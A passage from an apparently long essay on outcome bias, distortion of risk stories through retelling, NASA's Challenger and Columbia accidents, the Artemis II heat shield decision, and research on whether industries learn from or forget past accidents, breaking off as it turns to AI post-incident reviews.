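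Believing that outcomes should not count does not seem to prevent outcome bias. Baron and Hershey asked their last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven had shown the bias. In the replication, only 44 people thought the outcome should not count, and they too rated successful decisions more highly.

Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes reasonable. If a doctor might have known something that the rater does not, a patient's death suggests that the risk was higher than it looks. Baron and Hershey tried to rule out such hidden knowledge with simple gambles, in which a fair roulette wheel decided the outcome and the rater knew all the odds. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, raters gave his decision to gamble an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

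In other versions, the man turned the gamble down, and Baron and Hershey varied what it would have paid him. These versions most closely resemble a company holding back a product. Raters gave the decision to take the safe $200 a score of 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 when it would have won. People who withhold a model seldom get this extra credit for caution, because the loss they averted isn't visible.

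A good outcome may also help turn a decision into a precedent. Aiyer and colleagues asked whether most people would have chosen the operation, and participants were somewhat more likely to say yes when it had succeeded (4.04 against 3.78 on a five-point scale). The result is exploratory, but it suggests that a lucky outcome can make a choice seem normal as well as wise.

The strength of outcome bias varies. Among 181 doctors and medical students, more senior people showed less of it, but the researchers could not tell whether the senior people had learned better judgment or had just become less willing to change their minds. In its main planned test, *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce the bias in ratings of how ethical a decision was. Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that the bias affects later choices. Aiyer and colleagues cite research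 finding that basketball coaches were more likely to revise their strategy after a loss, even one too narrow to be informative.

### What ten retellings do to a warning

All these participants read about the past directly. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied what happens when people hear about a danger from each other. They ran 15 chains of conversations about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is controversial, and analyzed up to ten people in each chain. The first person had 18 minutes to read six media articles, which gave different views of the chemical, and then discussed it freely with the second person, who talked to the third, and so on.

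Most of the content disappeared as it was passed along. In one typical chain, the first conversation included 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the next conversation and 3 reached the end, all distorted. Participants added 7 new pieces along the way, and 2 of those survived. The chains also grew less alike. At the first position, an average of 53% of the information in one chain was missing from another, and by the tenth this rose to 87%. One group ended up focusing on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and another on environmental damage.

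The judgment of danger survived retelling better than the facts behind it. Moussaïd and colleagues classed each sentence as alarming, reassuring or neutral. They estimated from fitted curves that about 24% of the original number of alarming sentences remained at the tenth position, but only 11% of the reassuring ones. This does not prove that alarming information always survives better, because the participants were, on average, already rather worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics.

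People who thought triclosan was dangerous tended to drop reassuring statements and add alarming ones when they passed the message on, and less worried people did the opposite. The correlation was weak (0.25), and the researchers measured people's opinions after the conversations, so talking about the dangers could have caused some of the worry. The effect on listeners was clearer. The further a message was from a listener's initial view, the more that view tended to move toward it (a correlation of 0.55).

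Moussaïd and colleagues turned this into a simple model. Let *a*₀ be the listener's initial view of the danger, from 0 to 1, and let *m* be the share of alarming statements among those that take a side. After the conversation, the listener's view is

*a* = *a*₀ + *s*(*m* − *a*₀)

where *s* is the influence factor. At 0 the listener ignores the message, and at 1 the listener adopts it completely. The experiment gave an estimate of about 0.45, so a listener who starts at 0.4 and hears a message at 0.8 ends up at 0.58. That listener then becomes the teller and adds or drops statements at random, with the odds tilted toward the new view.

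In the model, retelling within a group that already agrees removes most of a balanced message's effect, even though nobody rejects the message and everyone is open to influence. Suppose everyone starts out fully convinced of the danger (*a*₀ = 1), and the first person hears ten alarming statements and ten reassuring ones. This lowers that person's view to about 0.78. They are still worried, so their retelling is on average slightly more alarming than what they heard. After ten retellings, about 84% of the statements are alarming, and the next listener's view falls only to 0.93. If the group instead starts out convinced that there is no danger, about 84% of the statements are reassuring after ten retellings.

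In the researchers' simulations, a message that initially opposed a group's opinion could eventually strengthen it. A neutral message in a neutral group could also drift to either extreme, because chance changes reinforced themselves. A company that lost most of its worried employees, or most of its unworried ones, would presumably come to resemble a like-minded group, and its account of an old decision would shift to fit the views of those who stayed.

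This prediction about like-minded groups comes from the simulations, since the real chains mixed people with different views. The estimate of 0.45 is also rough, because hardly anyone had heard of triclosan and Moussaïd and colleagues had to use opinions about chemicals in general as a stand-in for the listeners' initial views.

### From the laboratory to an organization

None of these experiments follows an account from a past decision, through several retellings, to a new choice. Tinsley and colleagues measured choices but did not have people pass the story on. Moussaïd and colleagues had people pass on information, but it was about a chemical instead of a decision, and they measured opinions instead of choices. Combining the two results is reasonable, but is still an inference.

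Most participants also judged alone or talked in pairs. In a company, a colleague who was there can correct a distorted account, which might stop the distortion early. But the distortion could persist if it comes from someone senior, such as the chief executive, and nobody wants to correct them.

The stakes in these experiments were usually hypothetical, but Dillon and Tinsley paid some of their students according to results, and Meyer (2012), in *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes*, gave participants a monetary incentive in two experiments on protection against hurricanes. Even so, paying students poorly reproduces the pressure of a launch date or a risk to one's career. Real stakes might make people check their memories more carefully, or give them a stronger motive to remember what suits them.

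Another difference is that a chain of ten conversations fits into one experimental session, whereas a safety story may circulate for years among people who hear it many times from different colleagues. Repetition could restore facts that a single chain loses, or it could entrench an early mistake. The Nixon study lasted up to six months, but it tested people's memory of their own forecasts, not of a story they had heard from others.

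Finally, people in the triclosan chains had no written source to check. The researchers shut down the computer after the first person had read the articles, and everyone else depended on the previous speaker. An organization with good files could recover the missing facts, and a dated forecast would expose the kind of false memory found in the Nixon study. Files would probably help less with outcome bias, since Baron and Hershey's participants had the odds and options in front of them and still rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

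## How did past launches become precedents at NASA?

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing the seven people aboard. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed. Engineers had been finding damage to these seals for years, and each time they and their managers had concluded that the shuttle could keep flying.

The official investigation left an unusually full record of those conclusions in the US National Archives. Diane Vaughan spent most of a decade studying it for her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which made the normalization of deviance widely known. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) explains how she worked through the documents and why she abandoned her initial explanation.

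### How damage became normal

The shuttle's boosters came in segments, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. At each joint between segments, a primary O-ring and a backup kept hot gas from escaping. Under the design specifications, the rings should not have eroded at all. When they did, Vaughan found, NASA went through the same five steps:

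1. Engineers treat the damage as a sign of potential danger.
2. NASA officially acknowledges the increased risk.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Engineers and managers formally accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

When NASA first accepted O-ring erosion, it set a numerical standard for tolerable damage. After a successful flight, that standard became a precedent for flying with erosion again. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which revisited the O-ring history after NASA lost a second shuttle, people then stopped taking erosion as a warning because the joint seemed to be behaving as predicted. If worse damage did not cause a disaster, engineers added it to their "experience base", which the board compared to an elastic waistband. The standard loosened because each review started from the damage NASA had last accepted instead of from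 the specifications.

In January 1985 a shuttle launched after three nights of unprecedented cold. Engineers later found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring and reached the backup, a sign that the joint had nearly failed. They still judged the risk acceptable, because the erosion was within their experience, the backup was undamaged, and Florida was unlikely to get so cold again. They realized they needed better data on how low temperatures affected the rings, but the work had low priority because they had classified the problem as minor.

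Also in 1985, after extensive O-ring damage on a mission, managers imposed a "launch constraint" on the boosters. The project manager then waived it before every remaining flight that year, although the joint still had the same flaw. On 31 July, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to the company's vice president for engineering "to insure that management is fully aware" of the erosion problem, in a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center. In the month before *Challenger*'s launch, NASA closed the problem in its reporting system.

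People inside NASA did not see the steady decline that is obvious in a summary. Several flights without damage might follow one with damage, and other problems seemed more pressing. A booster manager told Vaughan that, compared with parachute problems, "we were just eroding O-rings." Parachutes took up far more of the working day than the joints did, the manager said, because a booster sank if its parachutes failed and was expensive to replace.

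Doubts also disappeared as information moved up the organization. Before each launch, NASA examined the risks in a four-level Flight Readiness Review. At the lowest level, engineers brought thick packages of charts and argued all day. By the top level, the material was down to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data was gone. As in the triclosan conversations, people passed on the judgment more reliably than the facts behind it.

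On the evening before *Challenger*'s launch, the forecast was colder than anything in the engineers' experience. In a teleconference of 34 people, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, responded by repeating Thiokol's own reasons for approving earlier flights. "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" he asked. The engineers who now objected had produced the risk assessments behind those approvals, so their earlier work undercut their objection.

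Thiokol's engineers also had no test data on cold. Boisjoly could say only that cold was "away from goodness in the current data base." The engineers normally had to prove that a launch was safe, but this time they had to prove that it was unsafe. During a break in the call, Thiokol's managers voted without them and reversed the recommendation not to launch.

### Did the managers break the rules?

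The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the people who made the final decision to launch did not know about the recent O-ring problems or the engineers' continuing opposition. It was harsher on lower-level managers. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission believed that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. In the simpler popular account, which journalists drew from the Commission's report, managers knew that the launch was dangerous and broke safety rules to stay on schedule.

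Vaughan at first believed the popular account. She wanted a case of organizational misconduct to compare with others, and chose *Challenger* because the Commission had identified rule violations. Thirteen months into the project, she examined three of the most controversial violations and found that all three actions had complied with NASA's rules.

Members of the Commission misunderstood the waivers because they thought a launch constraint was supposed to stop flights and that waiving it meant ignoring it. At NASA, a constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception once engineers had analyzed the risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, was astonished to see the words "acceptable risk" on booster charts, and compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle.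 According to a NASA document from before the first shuttle flight, engineers had to decide whether the risks that remained after all their precautions were acceptable.

The Commission also misreported a crucial memo, even though it had a copy. It wrote that NASA had rejected its engineers' judgment that the booster design was unacceptable, citing this 1977 memo by Leon Ray, a NASA technician. But when Vaughan found the memo, she saw that what Ray had called unacceptable was leaving the design unchanged. He had listed ways to fix it, and he later joined the team that made the fixes.

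Vaughan attributes such mistakes to haste and hindsight. The Commission had three months, relied on briefings from its investigators, and searched the files by keyword, which separated documents from their context. Because the investigators knew how the launch had ended, they looked for witnesses who could explain what had gone wrong. Fifteen working engineers had taken part in the teleconference, but only the seven who had opposed the launch testified.

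Vaughan instead worked through the decisions in chronological order and compared what people said after the accident with records of what they had done at the time. She put off interviewing five key managers until 1992 because she expected them to repeat the public record unless she knew enough to ask different questions. Hindsight could still have affected her account, since she also relied on about 9,000 pages of interviews that investigators had conducted after the accident, but she could check the interviews against the earlier records.

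Vaughan may sometimes have gone too far in making warnings look routine. In a 1985 memo, Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe", which she interprets as a standard label that NASA applied to more than 700 shuttle parts. Managers may well have taken it that way. But he wrote the memo specifically to make sure management understood the problem, so he probably meant the word as more than a label.

Vaughan concluded that the launch was a "mistake, not misconduct". Replacing managers and enforcing the rules could have made another accident less likely if the managers had knowingly broken those rules, but if they had followed them, their replacements would probably make similar decisions under the same pressures. In that case, NASA would need to change how it turned damage it had accepted into a baseline for later launches, and relieve the budget and schedule pressures that made a thorough fix hard to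 justify.

The schedule mattered in Vaughan's account too, but she found that NASA was still willing to delay launches. It had already delayed *Challenger* three times, and the engineers who opposed its launch had previously initiated a two-month delay.

### The same path to *Columbia*

After *Challenger*, the managers responsible for the launch decision moved to other jobs or retired early. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how NASA also reviewed its list of critical components, set up systems for tracking anomalies, opened every level of the Flight Readiness Review to engineers, and created a new safety office. The shuttle then flew 87 missions without a major accident.

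On 1 February 2003, *Columbia* broke apart on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck the shuttle's wing. In a chapter called "History As Cause", the board described how the foam problem had developed in the same way as the O-ring problem.

The shuttle's designers did not predict foam debris either. But NASA had always expected to repair the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles between flights, so people came to see foam damage as routine maintenance. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers gave this event a lower classification than similar earlier events, and eventually moved the deadline for a fix until after *Columbia*'s flight. Engineers reasoned that the hit had done no serious harm and that one so large was unlikely to recur, much as they had about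 cold in 1985. NASA did not test what such foam would do to the front edge of a wing.

While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" and wanted proof that the strike was dangerous, but only the images could have provided that proof. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, repeatedly described foam as a maintenance issue. Engineers had not documented growing concern about the foam as they had about the O-rings, so the belief that foam was harmless may have been even more secure.

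One of the reforms after *Challenger* made the problem worse by making it official that an anomaly was less worrying if it had happened before. NASA started to label anomalies "in-family" if they fell within past experience, so that staff could concentrate on unfamiliar ones. Foam strikes counted as in-family and therefore received less attention.

### What NASA's story of *Challenger* left out

NASA drew its official lessons from the Commission's report, but Vaughan argues that the report omitted some of the causes. The Commission attributed schedule pressure to NASA alone and did not discuss how budget decisions by the White House and Congress had contributed. It described the agency's "can-do" attitude but made no recommendation about it. It also blamed individual managers for failing to pass on information, without considering how their power over engineers discouraged dissent.

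NASA mostly limited its repairs to the problems the Commission had identified, and even those repairs were incomplete. The new safety office never got the direct authority the Commission had recommended, and safety staff at each center depended on the activities they oversaw for funding. Later cost-cutting reduced the number of safety staff, and managers undid other improvements.

The story of reform may have made NASA less careful. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA's many changes supported the belief that the system was safe and that engineers understood the foam problem. The long run of successful missions encouraged the same belief. But by the earlier calculation for clean records, 87 missions without an accident are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about one in 30.

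More recent retellings leave out more detail. Scientific American's *40 years after Challenger disaster, NASA faces safety fears on Artemis II* (2026) describes an engineer who raised concerns about the cold on the morning of the launch, but doesn't mention the teleconference the evening before. It credits the investigation report to NASA officials, although a presidential commission wrote it. The article does say that recurring damage lulled managers into overlooking the danger, but it blames "launch fever" and omits that engineers had formally approved the damage, flight after flight. Someone who knew only this version could reasonably conclude that NASA needed more patient managers, and never ask how its engineers decided what damage was acceptable.

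### Objections to Vaughan's account

Before publication, Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed. Boisjoly, who had opposed the launch more vigorously than any other Thiokol engineer, told her, "You make us sound like puppets." If culture, budgets and procedures explain what everyone did, it is hard to hold anyone responsible.

The board, which adopted much of Vaughan's analysis, insisted that individuals remain accountable for their actions, but argued that NASA could not solve the problem just by removing them. These positions are compatible, since Mulloy can deserve blame for how he treated the engineers' warning even if another manager with the same history of approvals would probably have done the same. The board also worried about diluted responsibility, and complained that when everyone signed a Flight Readiness Review, no one was in effect accountable.

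Another objection is that Vaughan chose a case that ended in disaster. Anyone who works backward from an accident can find warnings that people accepted. But NASA flew with known flaws in many parts, and most of them never destroyed a shuttle. The *Challenger* case can therefore show how a danger comes to seem acceptable, but not how often this leads to an accident.

Vaughan's partial answer is that NASA halted flights to correct clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but accepted foam and O-ring damage because the danger was ambiguous and the shuttle seemed to tolerate it. In 1996, seven years before *Columbia*, she also warned that the same conditions would produce another accident. That warning is better evidence than an explanation constructed afterward. The board later reached similar conclusions, but they are not entirely independent support because Vaughan worked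 on its staff as a researcher and writer.

### The Orion heat shield

A more recent NASA decision allows a comparison of the arguments made before a flight with its result. In 2022 the Orion capsule returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed trip around the Moon, with large chunks missing from its heat shield. NASA then had to decide whether to send four astronauts on Artemis II with a shield of the same design.

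NASA kept the Artemis II heat shield and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere so that the shield would face more stress for a shorter time. Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate* reports that replacing the shield would have caused a significant delay, and that NASA already planned a different one for Artemis III. The agency did not test the new path on an uncrewed flight first.

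Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who flew on the first shuttle mission after *Columbia*, thought NASA was repeating its past mistakes. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026), he argued that the agency's main analytical tool could flag conditions in which small samples might crack, but could not predict whether chunks would break off a full-sized heat shield. He compared it with a model from before *Challenger* that estimated O-ring erosion without representing how the joint opened under load. He also compared it with the program engineers used to assess the foam strike on *Columbia*, which was far outside the program's tested range. He pointed out that after *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the joint instead of just waiting for warmer weather, and argued by analogy that changing Orion's path was not enough.

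Camarda also describes a meeting at NASA headquarters on 8 January 2026, where he asked about material that had broken off in a 2019 ground test. By his account, Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, answered, "Hindsight is 20/20." That remark doesn't settle whether engineers should have investigated the result at the time.

Others saw the same accidents as a reason for confidence. Tracy Dillinger, who manages NASA's safety culture program, told Scientific American that *Challenger* had exposed aspects of the agency "which hopefully no longer exist". Jennifer Levasseur, a historian at the Smithsonian, expected NASA's leaders to make hard choices because many of them grew up remembering the shuttle disasters. Her argument is weak, because *Challenger* was more recent for *Columbia*'s managers and they still accepted the risk of foam strikes.

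NASA had better arguments that did not depend on its history. It had data from the Artemis I flight and from ground tests. It also told CNN, in a statement that KEYT published, that changing how it made the shield would introduce new uncertainties. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who took part in NASA's review of the damage, acknowledged that every flight leaves "a lingering doubt" but considered the risk acceptable.

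Camarda called the plan "playing Russian roulette", a comparison Feynman had made about the shuttle. The board had rejected Feynman's comparison because it thought the comparison could be made only in hindsight, since people at NASA had not believed they were gambling with lives. That objection does not apply to Camarda, who gave his warning before the flight.

Artemis II landed safely on 10 April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported the landing under the heading "It paid off", but a safe return was likely even if the critics were right. Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer who opposed the decision, had estimated the risk of failure at between one in five and one in 50, so even by his highest estimate the astronauts had an 80% chance of surviving.

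The condition of the shield was much more informative. NASA counted nine damaged areas, compared with 103 on Artemis I (Lausson, 2026, *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes*). Before re-entry, Orion's program manager, Howard Hu, had predicted some loss of charred material but less than on Artemis I (National Geographic, *Artemis II's last test*). Camarda had written that changing the re-entry path would do little to prevent the damage. The result matched NASA's forecast rather than Camarda's, which is good evidence that the agency understood the problem better than he thought. But it would be outcome bias to judge from the result alone whether NASA had enough evidence to risk a crew without another test flight.

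The Orion decision is a useful example of arguing from precedent, but it only partly parallels the O-ring case. NASA investigated the shield damage and changed the flight, and it had not accepted worse damage over a series of missions. Before the flight, a commentary in The Space Review still applied the idea of normalization to the decision. It predicted that the shield would crack but probably not fail catastrophically, and warned that people who have accepted a risk cannot tell when it has become too great.

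Artemis III will have a different heat shield, so the success of Artemis II is not much of a precedent for the shield. It could still become a precedent for flying a crew in a spacecraft with a known flaw after changing the flight path, without an uncrewed test. A manager who cites it that way should have to show that engineers understand the new flaw well enough to predict the damage.

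## Do industries learn from their accidents or forget them?

NASA is only one agency. To find out how organizations usually respond to accidents, researchers have compared failure records across whole industries. Several of these studies conclude that organizations learn a lot from failure. People who study individual accidents closely tend to be more pessimistic, and a flaw in the usual statistical method may explain part of the disagreement.

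### Rockets and railroads

In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) tried to distinguish the effects of failure and success on organizational learning. They examined more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. They found little significant learning from success, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), but acknowledged that other industries might differ.

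They also estimated how fast the learning wore off. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports that after a year, organizations retained 89% of the knowledge gained from failures but only 34% of that gained from successes. If knowledge kept fading at those rates, half of it would be gone in about six years after a failure and about eight months after a success.

One likely reason is that people investigate failures, write down the causes and assign responsibility, which gives later staff something to consult. But Madsen and Desai inferred "knowledge" from launch results, not from what anyone remembered, so their figures can't show whether later launches went better because the rockets had improved or because the story of past failures had been told well.

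Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, studied the accident costs of major US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate departed from its aspiration level, the railroad benefited less from its own operating and accident experience and more from that of other railroads. So a railroad seems to rely most on its own past when its accident rate is near its aspiration level, which is also when it has the least reason to question that past.

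A railroad can become safer without its staff retelling past accidents. Dahlin and Baum, in *My Accident or Yours?*, distinguish four ways of learning from failure. A railroad can analyze its own accidents, imitate how others responded to theirs, adopt an outside agency's recommendations about a particular accident, or comply with regulations based on accident patterns across the industry. Researchers can't tell from accident costs alone which kind of learning took place.

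### Learning that appears in random numbers

Researchers who visit organizations often find little learning from failure. Executives told the management scholar Amy Edmondson that perhaps 2% to 5% of their organizations' failures truly deserved blame, but that people treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. Edmondson concluded that many failures therefore go unreported and their lessons disappear. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, wondered why statistical studies kept finding the opposite, and traced part of the disagreement to their standard method. It predicts whether an attempt will fail from two running totals:

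chance of failure = *α* + *β*₁ × (earlier successes) + *β*₂ × (earlier failures)

*β*₂ tends to be negative even when nobody learns anything, although researchers interpret a negative value as learning because each past failure appears to make the next one less likely. Every launch between an organization's second and third failures succeeds, so the third failure comes after more successes than any other launch with two earlier failures. The same pattern occurs between any two consecutive failures, which makes *β*₁ positive. Since the overall failure rate isn't rising, *β*₂ has to be negative to compensate.

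Bennett and Snyder demonstrated the problem by simulating 1,000 attempts with a constant 1% chance of failure. In one simulated history, six attempts failed, and each past failure appeared to lower the chance of another by about three percentage points. Most of their repeated simulations also gave statistically significant results, partly because running totals drift in a way that makes ordinary significance tests unreliable.

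When Bennett and Snyder applied the standard method to liver transplants in the United States, centers seemed to learn from patients' deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as the one in random numbers. They therefore tried a simpler test on about 111,600 transplants from 1989 to 2011, asking whether a patient's death within a day affected the result of the center's next operation. The risk of such a death averaged about 1.1%, but was 0.7 percentage points higher if the previous patient had died that quickly. Deaths further back in the last ten operations generally made no difference.

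This test could miss slow learning. Transplants at a center were about nine days apart on average, so ten of them took roughly three months, and a center might need longer to investigate a death and change its procedures. Surgeons may also learn less from one death in an operation they know is dangerous than engineers learn from a lost rocket.

Bennett and Snyder list both the launch study and the 2007 railroad study among studies with similar designs. They don't claim to have refuted either one, because each study's extra controls might reduce the problem. The committee that gave their paper an award was more critical. It judged that unless researchers apply the suggested corrections, qualitative studies are more informative than quantitative ones on this question (Academy of Management, *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*). The 89% figure for launches is therefore doubtful until someone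 reanalyzes the data with a different method.

### Caution that rises and fades

Another way to detect learning is to look at what companies do after an error. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) developed a theory from NASA's two shuttle accidents and tested it on drug companies. Of the 146 companies in their sample, 48 had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to get approval for a new one, or having to add a prominent warning to a label.

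After a serious error, drug companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. This caution then declined, and the companies' other priorities led to new errors. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) lists several causes of forgetting, including staff turnover, new executives, reorganization, pressure from investors and long periods without a serious error. Polidoro said that no company in the sample both focused sharply on safety and excelled at its other goals.

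The cycle fits the idea that an accident makes an organization less willing to take risks until the memory fades. But a company might also reduce its testing because it has fixed the problem, and some of the extra testing may have been a regulator's condition for approving a drug. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what employees still said about the error, and patents and clinical trials are poor evidence of that.

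### Near misses that nobody recognizes

Learning only from accidents means waiting for harm to occur, and airlines now have very few accidents. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, therefore asked whether US airlines had learned from near misses between 1990 and 2007. The airlines had learned, but only from near misses in recognized categories that people knew had caused accidents before.

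Accident stories can help people understand near misses. An airline that remembers a runway collision has a reason to investigate when two aircraft nearly collide on a runway. It has no such story for a hazard that hasn't yet caused an accident. Being familiar with a hazard doesn't ensure that people take near misses seriously either, as NASA's experience with foam strikes showed.

Escalator fires were also familiar on the London Underground, and New Scientist's *Safety and the short-term memory* (1993) reports an average of 20 a year from 1958 to 1987. Smoke from some of them injured passengers, but none killed anyone, and the organization called them "smoulderings". Staff came to call the fire brigade only when a fire looked likely to get out of control, and managers did not carry out recommendations from earlier fires. In 1987 a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people. By the earlier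 calculation for clean records, almost 600 fires without a death could not rule out, at 95% confidence, a deadly fire about once a decade.

Even a known, deadly hazard may not get prompt attention. In 1979 an engine broke away from a DC-10 airliner in Chicago, and the crash killed 273 people. Choularton (2001), in *Complex learning*, notes that a similar accident had happened in Pakistan in 1977, and that the problem recurred in 1981 and 1982. The manufacturer had known about the problem before any of these accidents but had put the odds at one in a billion. It eventually dealt with the problem by installing a device that cost a few thousand dollars.

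### Accidents that came back

In *Lessons from Disaster* (1993), a book of case histories, Trevor Kletz remarks that organizations have no memory. He describes four serious accidents in the British chemical industry that recurred ten or more years later in the same company, sometimes at a different plant.

In 1928, workers were modifying a large gas pipe that they had isolated by closing a valve. The valve leaked, someone struck a match to see by, and the explosion killed one man. The accident report recommended always inserting a slip-plate, a solid plate that blocks the pipe, rather than relying on a valve alone. The next year, the company repeated this advice in a safety handbook that it gave every employee.

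By 1967 the company had opened a second site 10 kilometers away, where fitting slip-plates was not "custom and practice", according to IChemE. A fitter there opened a pump with no slip-plate in place while a valve was open, and hot oil caught fire, killing three men and destroying the unit. People at the second site remembered that fire, but those at the original site did not. In 1987 workers at the original site isolated a hydrogen pipe with valves alone, two of which leaked, and an explosion injured a welder. The report on the explosion recommended slip-plates but did not mention either earlier accident, and Kletz thought its author probably hadn't heard of them.

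Kletz estimated that most of a plant's staff change within about ten years. Then someone who wants to save money asks, "Why are we using this unnecessary equipment?" If nobody can answer, the company may remove a safeguard that has worked so well that no recent accident shows why it is needed. The question is sensible, and sometimes the equipment really is unnecessary.

Written reports help only if people know to look for them. In 1968, a blocked vent caused a tank to burst, killing two men. The plant's staff had never heard of a fatal accident in 1948, also involving a blockage, that happened 200 meters away. Someone in the safety department vaguely remembered it, which prompted a search for the report. Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* describes this as a general habit among companies, which investigate accidents and make changes but then file the reports and soon forget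 them.

Companies can also abandon a safeguard to solve a more noticeable problem. After a propylene fire in 1956, one company kept equipment for liquefied gases outdoors or in open-sided buildings, where small leaks would disperse. Twelve years later, it enclosed a new compressor house to protect a nearby workshop from noise. Builders had just finished the walls when a report arrived that an ethylene explosion in an enclosed building at an associated company had killed four men. The company asked the builders to take the walls down.

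These cases show that forgetting can be lethal, but not how often organizations forget. Kletz chose accidents that recurred, so his cases leave out accidents that were prevented because people remembered earlier ones. Even his best example is partly conjecture, because he did not know why the company stopped using slip-plates. He suggested that its plants might not have been designed to take them. In that case, people could have remembered the reason for the rule and still found the rule too much trouble to follow.

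### Stories that keep operators wary

Some organizations appear to remember better. *High-reliability organizations* run hazardous operations, such as air traffic control or nuclear power, with unusually few serious accidents. Researchers who study them attribute this partly to constant attention to small failures. According to normal accident theory, however, accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other.

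Stories are one way to maintain that attention. In *Knowing stories that matter*, Jan Hayes and Sarah Maslen (2015) argue that experienced professionals in hazardous industries use stories of past incidents to imagine how their own decisions could go wrong. Such stories make an uneventful shift seem less reassuring and give operators a reason to shut something down before there is proof of danger. They therefore counter the pressure that the *Challenger* engineers faced to prove that launching was unsafe.

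Carl Macrae studied airline safety investigators, whose job is to find such stories. LSE's review explains that they use rules of thumb to interpret brief deviations, and depend on arrangements that encourage staff to report errors in an industry sensitive to misconduct. Madsen also found that NASA recorded and used near misses better when its leaders emphasized both safety and the project's importance, according to Design World. *Columbia* flew during a period when people reported few near misses.

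This evidence explains well how stories might make people more careful, but it is weaker on whether the stories reduce accidents. Researchers often choose these organizations because of their good records, and an unsafe organization might tell equally vivid stories. Interviews are also better evidence of how managers think about incidents than of which responses work. In *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations*, Kutsch, Siala and colleagues (2025) interviewed 103 managers at a large European defense organization and identified eight ranges of response, which managers adjusted according to whether they saw an incident as a near miss or an accident.

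### What makes a story protective

None of these studies tests whether the way an accident is retold affects the number of later accidents. But Kletz's cases suggest why some stories help more than others.

A useful story describes the hazard in terms that people elsewhere can recognize. Staff at a third company in the same group knew about the ethylene explosion, but they handled hydrogen, which they believed would disperse because it is much lighter. Their own enclosed compressor house then exploded. The story would have been harder to dismiss if they had heard it as one about flammable gas leaking into a closed building, rather than one about ethylene. Calling fires "smoulderings" had a similar effect on the Underground, because the word implied that a fire could not become serious.

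Without detail, people may remember the wrong part of a lesson. The 1928 report had also recommended good lighting for night work. One of the men who died in 1967 was an electrician setting up temporary lights, so Kletz inferred that the company had remembered this advice but forgotten the slip-plates. A story of how the gas got past a closed valve would have made clear which precaution mattered most.

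Someone who was at the accident can supply this detail and answer listeners who insist that "our plant is different". This may be why Kletz preferred discussions to lectures. Chemical Processing quotes an account of a plant where, after the engineers moved off site, telephone calls and visits did not replace the informal conversations in which people often pass on vital information. But witnesses retire, and they are as prone to hindsight bias as anyone else.

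A story depends less on witnesses when it is linked to a rule. The company had a rule about slip-plates in 1929, but it lapsed, so writing the rule down was not enough. A story without a rule leaves each operator to decide what to do. When the two are linked, people who hear the story know what to do, and anyone who wants to drop the rule can find out what it is for.

Occasionally a rule can itself make people take a danger seriously, even if they have never heard about past accidents. The early US Air Mail Service put enormous pressure on its pilots to deliver on time, and 31 of its first 40 pilots died. After a strike over safety in 1919, a field manager who disagreed with a pilot about whether the weather was too dangerous had to fly a circuit of the airfield with the pilot. Choularton reports that this rule and other measures significantly reduced deaths over three years.

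## How far can accounts written after an incident be trusted?

Many stories organizations tell about accidents began as a *post-incident review*, a written inquiry into an accident, failure or near miss. A review usually contains more facts than later retellings, so people turn to it to check a story. But reviews can also be wrong, and their mistakes can last because few readers go back to the documents behind them. The Presidential Commission had Leon Ray's memo about the O-rings but misreported it, and Vaughan noticed only because she found the memo herself. AI companies have also begun to publish reviews, often of failures in their own models.

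### What a reviewer has to decide

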